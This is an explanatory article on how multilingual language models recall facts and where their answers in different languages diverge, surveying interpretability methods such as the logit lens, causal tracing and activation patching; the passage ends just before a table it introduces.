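# Where in the forward pass cross-lingual factual answers diverge

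## What happens inside a model when the same question is asked in two languages?

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that reads and writes many languages. It can answer a factual question correctly in one language and wrongly in another, which researchers call cross-lingual factual inconsistency. Comparing the answers reveals the inconsistency but says little about where the model's computations for the two languages diverge, so several research groups have looked for that point inside the models.

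In one example from *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) prompted LLaMA2, an open Meta model whose training text was about 90% English, with the Chinese for "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:". In the middle of the network, the leading candidate for the next word was the English "Ottawa", but the model then output 多伦多 (Toronto). Wang and colleagues attribute the error to a failed switch from English into Chinese late in the computation.

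The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers (32 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2) then revises these vectors one layer at a time. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. A forward pass is one complete run from the input tokens through all the layers to a prediction of the next token.

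Each layer adds two things to a hidden state. The attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and only from earlier ones, because models of this kind read from left to right. The feed-forward block, usually known as the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on each position by itself. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update as follows, leaving out normalisation and bias terms:

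x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here x(i, ℓ) is the hidden state of token i after layer ℓ, a is the contribution of attention, and m is the contribution of the MLP.

The Chinese name for Canada is at the start of the prompt, but the model takes its answer from the final token position, which here is the colon after "The answer is". Only attention moves information between positions, so it must carry whatever the layers have assembled about Canada to that colon. After the last layer, the model converts the colon's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the most probable one normally becomes the first token of the answer. (Longer answers take several forward passes.) Wang and colleagues saw "Ottawa" by applying this last step early, to the hidden state of a middle layer, a technique called the logit lens.

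Researchers write this kind of fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa). The prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object.

### The 2023 account of recall in English

Most of the multilingual work starts from Geva and colleagues' findings in English. They studied GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers) on about 1,200 queries each, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). They kept only queries that the model answered correctly, and they described recall as a sequence of three steps.

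Recall begins at the subject's name, where the hidden state at the last token gains attributes of the subject over successive layers. For "Joe Montana", an American football player, the top words at that position in GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Geva and colleagues took the top 50 words at that position and counted how many also occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. Switching off ten consecutive MLP blocks in the early layers of GPT-2 reduced it by about 88%, while switching off attention blocks reduced it by less than 30%. The early MLPs therefore add most of the attributes.

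Next, information travels to the final token position. This was tested by stopping the final token from attending to chosen words over a run of neighbouring layers and measuring the probability of the correct answer. Blocking the words that express the relation lowered that probability by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and did so at later layers, so the relation reaches the final position before the subject does.

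The last step is extraction, which attention mainly performs in these models. For 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, at least one attention block added to the final position a vector whose top word was the eventual answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. In the subject's hidden state, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the candidates, so attention was not just copying but selecting, from a great many attributes, the one that matched the relation.

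A sample of correct English answers cannot show how recall fails, let alone how it fails in Chinese. Later studies both extended and revised the account. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiments on three multilingual models. Information about the subject still reached the final position late. But in XGLM and EuroLLM, the two models with a GPT-like architecture, the MLP blocks played a prominent part in extracting the object, and relation information no longer flowed strictly before subject information. The final position also had to receive information about which language to answer in, which an English-only model doesn't need.

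Some multilingual models may differ from the 2023 account because of their architecture rather than language. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-style models, but in models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, it locates factual associations more in attention.

Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, describe a longer pipeline built around the English mechanism. In their account, a multilingual model recalls the fact largely in English, whatever the language of the prompt, and then needs a further stage to translate the English answer into the language of the question.

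### Where two languages can part

The Chinese and English runs for Canada could therefore diverge at any of three stages. In subject resolution, the model turns the name in the prompt into a representation of the entity it refers to. In retrieval, it brings to the final token position the object that fits the subject and relation. In conversion, it turns that object into words of the output language. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the earlier studies in similar terms: a model may fail to map the prompt into representations shared across its languages, or fail to decode the answer from them.

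The model may also answer inconsistently because it never learned the fact. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, identify this as a separate cause of inconsistency but leave it out of their study. It remains a possible explanation because a missing fact and a failed retrieval can produce the same output.

The four explanations make different predictions about the hidden states, at least for a model that does its recall in one shared space:

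| Explanation | Middle layers, at the subject's name | Middle layers, at the final token position | Same question in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject resolution fails | Hidden states differ from those of the English run, or fit another entity | Correct object weak or absent | Correct answer |
| Retrieval fails | Hidden states resemble those of the English run | Correct object weak or absent | Correct answer |
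| Conversion fails | Hidden states resemble those of the English run | Correct object strong, then overtaken in the last layers | Correct answer |
| Fact never learned | Hidden states may still resemble those of the English run | Correct object weak or absent | Wrong answer, except by a lucky guess |

Under this scheme, the Ottawa prompt looks like a conversion failure, but most cases are harder to classify. At the final token position, misidentifying Canada looks much the same as identifying it but failing to find its capital, because "Ottawa" doesn't appear in either case. Lu and colleagues sort wrong answers by whether the correct English answer appears in the middle layers and is then lost, or never appears. This distinguishes conversion failures from the other kinds, but telling those other kinds apart requires examining the subject's tokens, or changing them and seeing whether the answer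 improves.

The scheme also assumes that the middle layers are readable. Lu and colleagues describe what to expect under different assumptions about recall. If recall runs in English, the English answer should lead in the middle layers and the target-language answer should overtake it near the end. If recall runs in the language of the prompt, that language's answer should lead throughout. If recall runs in an internal code that belongs to no human language, no language should dominate consistently. In that last case, "Ottawa" could be missing from the list of candidates even though the model holds the right object in another form.

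The missing-knowledge explanation is more plausible for some models and facts than for others. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish facts that a model has stored from facts that it can recall. They count a fact as stored if the model can complete it when given the Wikipedia text that leads up to it, and as known only if the model also answers four differently worded questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts tested, but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without intermediate reasoning. The study varied the wording and direction of the questions, not their language, but a wrong answer in one language is likewise weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. The evidence is weakest for large recent models, because smaller ones had stored fewer of the facts.

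For local knowledge, the language that gives more accurate answers varies by model. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, each with an English translation, so a model can be correct in both languages, only in English, only in the original language, or in neither. On 13.6% of the items about particular regions, a pool of 23 models did no better than chance in either language, probably because the models lack those facts altogether. On regional questions, all four leading commercial models were more accurate in the original language, by 4.3 to 9.7 percentage points, while 18 of the 20 open-weight models were more accurate in English. Studies of hidden states need open weights, so they have mostly examined the kind of model that tends to be more accurate in English.

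### Measuring consistency

The usual measure of cross-lingual consistency goes back to Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *X-FACTR*. For two languages A and B it is

consistency(A, B) = (facts answered correctly in both A and B) ÷ (facts answered correctly in at least one of A and B)

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 facts right in English and 50 right in Chinese, and that 45 facts are right in both. The model is right in at least one language on 80 + 50 − 45 = 85 facts, so consistency is 45 ÷ 85, or about 0.53. This calculation excludes the 15 facts the model gets wrong in both languages.

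A gap in accuracy between the two languages limits how high this measure can go. Even if every fact answered correctly in Chinese were also answered correctly in English, the score in this example could not exceed 50 ÷ 80, or about 0.63. Low consistency may simply reflect low accuracy in the weaker language. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed one English-centred model through its training and found that each language's consistency with English closely tracked that language's own accuracy.

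For this reason, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) proposed an alternative in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*. Their score, RankC, compares how a model ranks a fixed set of candidate answers in two languages, giving most weight to the top-ranked candidates. A model that gives the same wrong answer in both languages therefore counts as consistent. Wang and colleagues kept the older measure, arguing that RankC relies on next-token predictions, which can be misleading when answers span several tokens.

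Scores on the older measure, the share of correct answers that two languages have in common, have been low for years. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues reported that English and Dutch, the most similar pair they found in multilingual BERT, shared only 34% of their correct answers. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a benchmark of local knowledge in 31 languages, reports less than 50% even for the best models it covers.

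Several studies of model internals take their questions from KLAR, a dataset that Wang and colleagues built from an earlier collection by Qi and colleagues. It has 2,619 facts in 17 languages, across 20 relations. Every prompt is a question followed by "The answer is:", so the answer always comes at the end, where a left-to-right model can produce it. Wang and colleagues left out relations with several correct answers. They also check the whole answer, not just its first token. When asked in Chinese which continent Vinson Massif is on, the model BLOOM answered "South America", which in Chinese begins with the same token as the correct answer, "Antarctica", so checking only the first token would have marked it correct.

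Much of KLAR is geography. Questions about official languages, capitals, and what a given city is the capital of make up 1,150 of the facts, or 44%. These facts are well documented, but the 560-million-parameter BLOOM answers only 47% of the set correctly in English, compared with 81% for LLaMA2. Missing knowledge could explain many of the errors made by a small model like BLOOM, so Wang and colleagues look for the causes of inconsistency in facts that the model gets right in English but wrong in another language.

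## How can researchers tell at which layer an answer went wrong?

Researchers can read a model's hidden states or intervene on them. Reading methods turn a hidden state into something a person can interpret, such as a list of words, without changing the forward pass. In an intervention, researchers change a hidden state partway through the pass and check whether the answer changes. Reading can show that information was decodable at a given layer, but only an intervention can show that later layers depend on it. Much of the evidence on cross-lingual inconsistency comes from reading methods, especially the logit lens.

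### Reading a hidden state

To make its prediction, a model normalises the last hidden state (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, does the same with the hidden state h(ℓ) after an earlier layer ℓ:

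lens(ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ)))

The result, as the explainer *J-Space* puts it, is the prediction the model would make if every later layer contributed nothing. Researchers sort the tokens by score and note the rank of the correct answer at each layer, usually at the final token position. Multilingual studies follow two ranks, one for the answer in the language of the question and one for its English equivalent. (Wang and colleagues number the top candidate 0 instead of 1.)

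The other common reading method compares hidden states without turning them into words. Researchers run the same question in two languages, take the hidden states u and v at the same layer, and compute their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It doesn't identify what the two states have in common, so a high value may reflect something trivial. LLaMA2, for example, usually treats the colon at the end of a KLAR prompt as a separate token. In the early layers, the comparison at the final position is therefore between one colon and another, and Wang and colleagues note that this raises similarity for most language pairs. English paired with Chinese or Japanese is an exception, because those languages have their own colon characters. BLOOM often merges the colon with the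 word before it, which lowers early similarity for an equally superficial reason.

Wang and colleagues control for the effect of punctuation by adding two comparisons. They compare "the capital of Canada" in one language with the same question in another language, then with "the capital of Spain", then with "the official language of Spain". The punctuation affects all three pairs, so a gap between the curves must come from the content. They interpret the gap between the first and second pairs as information about the object. But the second pair changes the subject too, from Canada to Spain, so the gap could also reflect the identity of the country, before the model has found any capital.

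### An answer can be readable and still go unused

A small invented model shows why the logit lens alone cannot settle how an answer came about. Its hidden states consist of four numbers, and its vocabulary has three tokens: "Ottawa", 渥太华 (Ottawa in Chinese) and 多伦多 (Toronto). Leaving out normalisation, the first number is the score of "Ottawa", the second that of 渥太华 and the third that of 多伦多. The fourth number affects no token's score, so the lens cannot show it. Someone asks in Chinese for the capital of Canada, and after layer 16 the hidden state at the final token position is

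h(16) = (4, 1, 2, 4)

The lens ranks "Ottawa" first, with a probability of about 84%. After the last layer, the three scores are 0, 5 and 2, and the model correctly outputs 渥太华. The model appears to have found the answer in English and then translated it.

Two quite different mechanisms would produce these readings. In model A, the later layers add the first number to the second (1 + 4 = 5) and then set the first to zero. In model B, they add the fourth number to the second (again 1 + 4 = 5) and also set the first to zero. Only model A makes its Chinese answer out of "Ottawa". To tell them apart, a researcher can delete the first number after layer 16 and let the remaining layers run:

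| | "Ottawa" | 渥太华 (Ottawa) | 多伦多 (Toronto) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 16, either model | 4 | 1 | 2 | – |
| After the last layer, either model | 0 | 5 | 2 | 渥太华 |
| Model A, first number deleted at layer 16 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 多伦多 |
| Model B, first number deleted at layer 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 渥太华 |

The distinction matters most when the answer is wrong. Suppose the fourth number had been 0 instead of 4. Model B would then output Toronto, even though "Ottawa" led at layer 16. The error would have occurred before layer 16, where the model failed to supply the one number its Chinese answer depends on, but the lens would show the same pattern as if the model had failed to convert "Ottawa" into Chinese.

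*PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining these methods to non-experts, warns that top-ranked tokens can mislead researchers, because later layers may overwrite them and the information those layers rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

### Changing a hidden state

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced for English models in 2022, takes three runs. The first is an ordinary run on a question the model answers correctly. In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model can no longer tell which country the question is about. The third run has the same noise, but the researcher restores one hidden state to its value from the first run. The indirect effect of that state is

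indirect effect = P(answer, noise with one state restored) − P(answer, noise only)

If the probability of "Ottawa" is 0.80 in the ordinary run, 0.10 with noise and 0.45 after the restoration, the indirect effect is 0.35. The restored state must contain information about Canada that the later layers use.

The choice of output measure can change the result. Fierro and colleagues repeated each trace with ten samples of noise and found that using probabilities exaggerated the importance of some tokens. In EuroLLM, probabilities made attention at the subject's last token appear to matter more than the MLP blocks at the final position. Because this was misleading, they based their main conclusions on raw scores.

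In attention knockout, the method behind Geva and colleagues' blocking experiments, the effect of cutting the final token off from a group of tokens is

relative change = (P(answer, blocked) − P(answer)) ÷ P(answer)

A fall from 0.80 to 0.32 is a relative change of −0.6. It shows that the final position depended on information from those tokens at those layers, but not what that information was. Fierro and colleagues could not trace the path of the relation this way, because the words outside the subject do more than express the relation.

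Each attention or MLP block makes a small contribution, so researchers intervene on these blocks in several neighbouring layers at once, and neither method can then pinpoint a single layer. In EuroLLM, which has 42 layers, Fierro and colleagues restored five layers at a time and blocked seven at a time, so a blocking result for layer 20 covers layers 17 to 23.

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another, without any noise:

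h(ℓ, run 2) ← h(ℓ, run 1)

In one of Fierro and colleagues' designs, the model runs on two prompts, "The capital of France is" and "The language spoken in Germany is". They copy the hidden state at the final token position from the first run into the second, then let the second run continue. If the output is still "German", the copied state has not changed the relation or object. If it is "Berlin", the copied state carried the relation, capital, which the later layers then applied to Germany. If it is "Paris", the copied state already contained the object. Repeating this at every layer shows the order in which the relation and object appear in the final token's hidden state, and varying the language of the two prompts shows when the output language appears there.

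When a model answers a question correctly in English but incorrectly in Chinese, researchers can copy the state at one layer of the English run into the Chinese run. If the Chinese answer improves, the later layers were able to use the English state, but the fault may not have begun at that layer.

Steering vectors are a less specific intervention. Instead of copying one state, the researcher averages the hidden states over many prompts of one kind, subtracts the average over another kind, and adds the difference to a new run:

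Δ(ℓ) = mean h(ℓ, prompts of kind 1) − mean h(ℓ, prompts of kind 2)

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ) + α · Δ(ℓ)

In one test, Lu and colleagues subtract the model's average state on factual questions from its average state on explicit requests to translate a word. They then multiply the difference by a number α, which sets the strength, and add the result to the model's state on factual questions. A change in the answer shows that the later layers respond to some difference between the two sets of prompts, but the prompts may differ in several ways at once.

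Steering and reading can give conflicting results. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared them on 12 tasks, including country capitals and English-to-Spanish translation, in six models. The lens counted as successful if, at its best layer, it ranked the correct token in the top ten for more than 10% of examples, and steering counted as successful if its accuracy exceeded 10%. Steering worked but the lens failed at every layer in 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, while the lens worked but steering failed in only 3. A more flexible decoder, a small trained neural network, recovered the answer in five of the 10.

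A blank reading is poor evidence that a model lacks the information. Successful steering at a layer also doesn't mean that the answer was already there. Nadaf's vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32. He concludes that the vectors act as instructions to carry out a task and do not contain the answer.

### Early layers and the output matrix

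The lens is least reliable at early layers, where it often lists common words that have little to do with the question. The unembedding matrix fits the hidden states of the last layer, and earlier layers may arrange the same information differently. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, therefore applies the lens only to the last ten layers. That is reasonable for a study of output, but subject resolution begins in the early layers. Lu and colleagues do not explore how their pipeline connects to this first stage, also because the lens is unreliable there.

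The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, first passes the hidden state through a learned correction, A(ℓ) · h(ℓ) + b(ℓ). As *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) explains, A and b are trained for each layer to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones. This gives more sensible readings at early layers, but makes it harder to tell at which layer a step happens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, points out that such a lens learns what usually follows from a state, including things that later layers have yet to compute. It could show "Ottawa" at a layer where the model has assembled only "Canada" and "capital".

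Patchscopes, a 2024 method from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, decodes a hidden state by inserting it into the forward pass of a separate prompt, and the model's own layers then turn it into text. Those layers do further computation, so the text may include information the original state did not contain.

The output matrix can also favour some tokens over others, because a token's score depends on the length of its row in the matrix as well as the row's direction. A longer row produces more extreme scores. The review of Anthropic's paper suggests that English tokens may have slightly longer rows because they are more common, which would bring them to the top of the list more often. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that less probable tokens tend to have longer rows, so the suggestion remains a guess. The bias towards frequent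 words is easier to see. In an example from *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026), the top six tokens for a Llama model are "the", "a", "in", "that" and two punctuation marks. After the paper's filter removes this bias, "activations" and "representations" are among the top six.

### Does an English word in the middle layers mean that the model works in English?

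The most direct recent test suggests caution. It uses the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they estimate how a small change in the hidden state would alter the last layer's hidden states, at the same position and at later ones, and average the effect over a large set of texts. The resulting matrix, J(ℓ), goes into the usual formula:

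Jacobian lens(ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ)))

In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) built one such lens from English texts and another from Chinese texts, and applied both to the same hidden states. On a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave its Chinese equivalent, 伦敦. Across 80 prompts, the two lenses' top tokens differed in 51% to 80% of cases, depending on the layer. In a second model, Ministral-3-8B, they differed in 64% to 100% of cases, compared with 1% to 10% for two lenses built from different texts in the same language.

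The plain logit lens involves no such texts, so these results don't overturn the studies that use it, but they do show that the language of the top word can come from the lens itself. The content was more stable than the language. At layer 26 of the Qwen model, the two lenses gave different top tokens on 51% of prompts, yet on 75% of prompts the same underlying feature of the output matrix contributed most to both lenses' top tokens. A lens reading of "Ottawa" is therefore better evidence that the state relates to Ottawa than that the model is working in English.

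*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) gives the logit lens more support. It runs the lens and activation patching on the same prompts, and adds up the probabilities of all tokens in a class, such as those in Cyrillic script, instead of tracking one word. The two methods mostly agree on the layers at which English and the various scripts emerge. But this agreement is about the language of the output, and doesn't establish that the lens is equally good at finding the layer where the model retrieves a fact.

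### First tokens and averages

At the final token position, the lens shows only candidates for the next token. If a tokenizer splits both "Antwerp" and "Antananarivo" after "Ant", researchers can't tell from a high rank for "Ant" which city the model is about to name. The Chinese names for South America and Antarctica pose the same problem. Checking the complete answer resolves the ambiguity in the output but not in the middle layers, where the lens still shows candidates for one token at a time.

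Shared spellings also make it hard to tell which language an answer is in. "Asia" is the same word in English and Spanish, so when Fierro and colleagues test the language of a patched answer, they count only objects whose spellings differ. *LinguaMap* (2026) assembles whole words from their pieces before identifying the language. Japanese and Chinese share so many characters that *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) only separates English tokens from all others. Some studies can choose a task that avoids the problem, though studies of factual questions seldom can. In *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025), the model cites a document by a single digit, which is one token in any language.

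Averaging over many questions can hide what happens in each of them. If the English answer has rank 1 for five questions and rank 999 for five others, the average rank is 500, which describes none of them. Lu and colleagues find such groups among the wrong answers in their data, so they plot the groups separately. The average rank can also improve greatly, for instance from 20,000 to 2,000, without the answer getting near the top. Wang and colleagues supplement their average curves for wrong answers with individual LLaMA2 prompts on which the English answer reaches the top, but selected prompts cannot show how common this is.

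Correct answers can also be a mixture of recalled facts and guesses. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model may complete with "Sweden" because it has stored the fact or because the name sounds Swedish. The rank of "Sweden" doesn't distinguish the two. A guess based on the name might well fail in a script that makes the name's origin harder to recognise. The model's answers in the two languages would then differ even though it hadn't recalled the fact in either.

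## Do the languages share one internal space, and when does the output language enter?

The idea that multilingual models work internally in English was popular before anyone had tested it. A 2023 Estonian news article described a machine that thinks in English and translates into Estonian at the last moment. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) quotes that description and tests it on three LLaMA2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

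Each prompt had one obvious next word. In the translation task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese equivalents and had to supply the Chinese for a fifth, such as 花 for "fleur" (flower). In the other two tasks, it had to repeat a Chinese word or fill the gap in a short Chinese sentence. Every Chinese word was a single token with a single-token English equivalent, so the logit lens could track the probabilities of both through the layers. On the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the English nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the network. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end, with a spike in the last five layers.

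It is tempting to conclude that the model answers in English and then translates, and later papers often cite the study that way. *LinguaMap*, for instance, lists it as evidence of internal "English-thinking". Wendler and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion because of a second measurement, which they call token energy. It compares the direction of a hidden state h with the rows w of the output matrix:

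E(h)² = (average of cos²(h, w) over all tokens) ÷ (average of cos²(w, w′) over all pairs of tokens)

Low token energy means that most of the hidden state lies in directions with little influence on any token's score. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, token energy stayed at about 20% until layer 70, so most of the hidden state had little effect on the choice of the next word while English led. Token energy then rose to about 30%, just as the leading candidate changed from English to Chinese. Wendler and colleagues infer that the middle layers work with concepts, and that the concept of a flower lies closer to "flower" than to 花 because the model saw so much more English in training. The directions with little influence on token scores can also hold other information, including which language the answer should be in, and the lens would not show it.

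### An English space or a neutral one?

"Ottawa" could therefore lead in the middle layers because the model represents a Chinese question as it would an English one and translates the answer later. It could also lead because the model represents questions from all languages in a common form that belongs to none of them but is closest to English words. Other languages need a conversion step in both cases, while English needs one only in the second, and probably an easier one.

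Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue for the English space in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* They had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the lens decoded an English equivalent of each word. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote about a boat on a lake in French, the nouns for water, lake and sun appeared first in English, but small grammatical words such as "du" and "le" did not. In Mandarin, 71% of words had an English precursor in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages. Shared spellings can't have inflated the Mandarin figures, as they might for French or Dutch.

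The same researchers then tried to steer the models towards a topic, such as animals, while keeping the output in a given language. Topic vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors computed from sentences in the output language. Schut and colleagues reason that if the space were language-neutral, vectors from every language should work equally well.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because English sentences may just give a cleaner estimate of a language-neutral concept. Llama's tokenizer, for example, splits English words in the test set into 1.39 tokens on average and German words into 2.12. The topic vectors from different languages also had a cosine similarity of around 0.8, so they pointed in much the same direction.

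A further experiment in the same paper used capital cities. Suppose that the hidden state for "The capital of Canada is" consists of a part for Ottawa and a part for English, and that the Dutch version has the same Ottawa part and a part for Dutch. A blend of the two states, with weight α on the Dutch one, is then

α · h(Dutch prompt) + (1 − α) · h(English prompt) = h(Ottawa) + α · h(Dutch) + (1 − α) · h(English)

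If two languages share a representation of the city and mark the language separately, blending their states should preserve the city and change only the language of the answer. The results roughly matched this prediction. When the city counted as correct in either language, accuracy on the blended states generally fell between the accuracies for the two languages. The models also preferred to answer in English. This preference shows that the two language markers don't carry equal weight, but it doesn't show that the representation of the city is English.

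Activation patching provides more direct evidence of sharing. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, asked whether a model keeps one concept of a book or a separate version for each language. They ran LLaMA2 on prompts to translate the word for "book" from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, into five different output languages. They averaged the hidden states at the last token of that word and inserted the average into a prompt to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. If C is the concept and each language adds a part of its own, the average over k languages is

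z(C) + (1 ÷ k) · [z(language 1) + … + z(language k)]

Averaging across languages should preserve the concept and blur the language parts together, unless the two are inseparable, in which case the model couldn't translate the average. The model produced the Chinese word for "book", and gave it a higher probability than when the inserted state came from a single language pair. Averaging over different example words within one language pair didn't produce this gain. The advantage of averaging across languages also appeared in Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 1.5 and Aya 23.

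This rules out fully separate concepts for each language, at least for simple, picturable nouns, but it doesn't rule out a shared space based on English. If LLaMA2 turned each language's word for "book" into the English "book", the average of five such states would still be "book", and the result would be the same.

Anthropic researchers took the computation apart in more detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in a 2025 study on the company's research site, Transformer Circuits Thread. They describe the model's activity in terms of features, which are components that each respond to something recognisable, such as smallness or a request for an opposite. They gave the model the same prompt in English, French and Chinese, asking for the opposite of "small", and then replaced one group of features at a time:

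- Features for "opposite", at the final token in the middle layers, gave way to features for "synonym". The model then produced a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- Features for "small", at that word's own position, gave way to features for "hot". The model produced the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
- Features that detect the language of the text, at the final token in the first few layers, gave way to those of another language. The output language changed, and the rest of the computation did not.

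The replacement features in the first two experiments came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. The synonym features, however, had to be about four times as active as normal before the answer changed.

English still had a special role. The features that promote a word for "large" had stronger direct connections to the English words, while French and Chinese outputs depended more on additional features that combine a meaning with a language. The Anthropic team concludes that the model's representation is truly multilingual, with English as the default output.

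These results favour a shared space biased towards English over a purely English one. The bias appears in the lens readings, the steering results and the connections to output words, but parts of the computation can move between languages without passing through an English word. A comparison on factual questions suggests that the role of English differs between models.

### The shared stretch in factual questions

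Wang and colleagues gave KLAR questions to LLaMA2 and to BLOOM, whose training text was about 31% English. They used an automatic classifier to identify the languages of the lens's top ten tokens at each layer. With Chinese questions, English dominated the middle and upper layers of LLaMA2, while the same layers of BLOOM contained a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other languages in Latin script. Within each model, the mixture changed little with the language of the question.

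The classifier's exact proportions deserve little weight because languages share spellings, although Wang and colleagues dropped tokens it classified with confidence below 0.5. The contrast between the models is more informative, because BLOOM's hidden states become similar across languages without a strong bias towards English. A shared space therefore does not depend on an English pivot.

Wang and colleagues again compared the similarity across languages of the same fact, different facts with the same relation, and unrelated facts. In both models, the similarity between unrelated facts fell at around layer 9, while the other two similarities stayed close together. From that depth, the final token's hidden state distinguishes a question about a capital from one about an official language, in much the same way across languages. The similarity between different facts with the same relation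 fell next, from layer 12 in LLaMA2 and layer 15 in BLOOM. Questions about Canada's capital in two languages then resembled each other more than either resembled a question about Spain's capital. The similarity between versions of the same fact peaked at about 0.8 and stayed high until layer 28 in LLaMA2 and layer 19 in BLOOM, then dropped.

Wang and colleagues interpret these curves as showing that the model first processes the relation, then extracts the object, and finally moves into the output language. The first step is the best supported, because the second and third curves differ only in the relation. The start of object extraction is less certain, because the second comparison changes the subject as well as the object.

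*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) finds a similar pattern in mathematics problems. Under the lens, the correct answer rises through the layers along similar curves in different languages. The hidden states of languages with plenty of training text were the most similar to those of English, so languages may share the space to different degrees.

Fierro and colleagues copied hidden states from English runs into Spanish ones to test whether a model could use an English state to answer a Spanish question. Similarity between the states cannot establish this on its own.

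### Relation first, then language, then object

Fierro and colleagues chose three models trained on a broader mix of languages than LLaMA2. Like LLaMA2, XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion) are decoder-only models, which use a single stack of layers to process the prompt and generate the answer. The third model, mT5 (3.7 billion), has two stacks. Its encoder processes the whole prompt, and its decoder generates the answer, using cross-attention at every layer to access the encoder's final output.

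The questions covered English and ten other languages. The researchers kept only those the model answered correctly, which left samples of very different sizes. XGLM was right on 43.7% of the English questions, 20.1% of the Russian ones and 5.1% of the Ukrainian ones. In Persian it got seven facts right, too few to analyse.

Researchers used causal tracing to test how much of the account of factual recall in English also applies to multilingual models. In earlier work on GPT-2 XL, restoring the early and middle MLP blocks at the subject's last token recovered much of the answer. EuroLLM showed the same effect in its early layers, and mT5 showed it throughout the encoder, but XGLM did not show it in any language, even English. Near the end of the network, all three multilingual models relied on both MLP and attention blocks, whereas GPT-2 XL relied on attention. Within each model, the pattern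 hardly varied across languages.

The knockout results were also consistent across languages. Cutting the final token off from the subject did the most damage in the later layers of every model. Cutting it off from the rest of the prompt did damage at all depths, but the effect was largest early in XGLM and peaked twice, early and late, in EuroLLM and mT5.

Languages differed more in the extraction step. Like Geva and colleagues, Fierro and colleagues counted the blocks whose top word was the eventual answer. An MLP block might only repeat an answer that attention had already supplied, so they also counted the cases in which no earlier attention block had extracted it. In XGLM and EuroLLM, MLP blocks extracted answers on their own in most languages, but in English, attention did most of the extraction, as in GPT-2 XL. In mT5, most extraction came from cross-attention, with peaks at decoder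 layers 19 and 22.

None of these experiments shows when the language of the answer is determined. To investigate this, Fierro and colleagues used three activation-patching designs, all of which copy the hidden state at the final token position of an English prompt. For example, the state from a question about the capital of France is copied into one of three other questions: an English one about the language spoken in Germany, a Spanish one about the capital of Germany ("La capital de Alemania es"), or a Spanish one about the official language of France ("El idioma oficial de Francia es"). The two capitals are spelled "París" and "Berlín" in Spanish, so the accent shows whether the answer is in Spanish or English. The table lists the expected answer for each possible content of the copied state.

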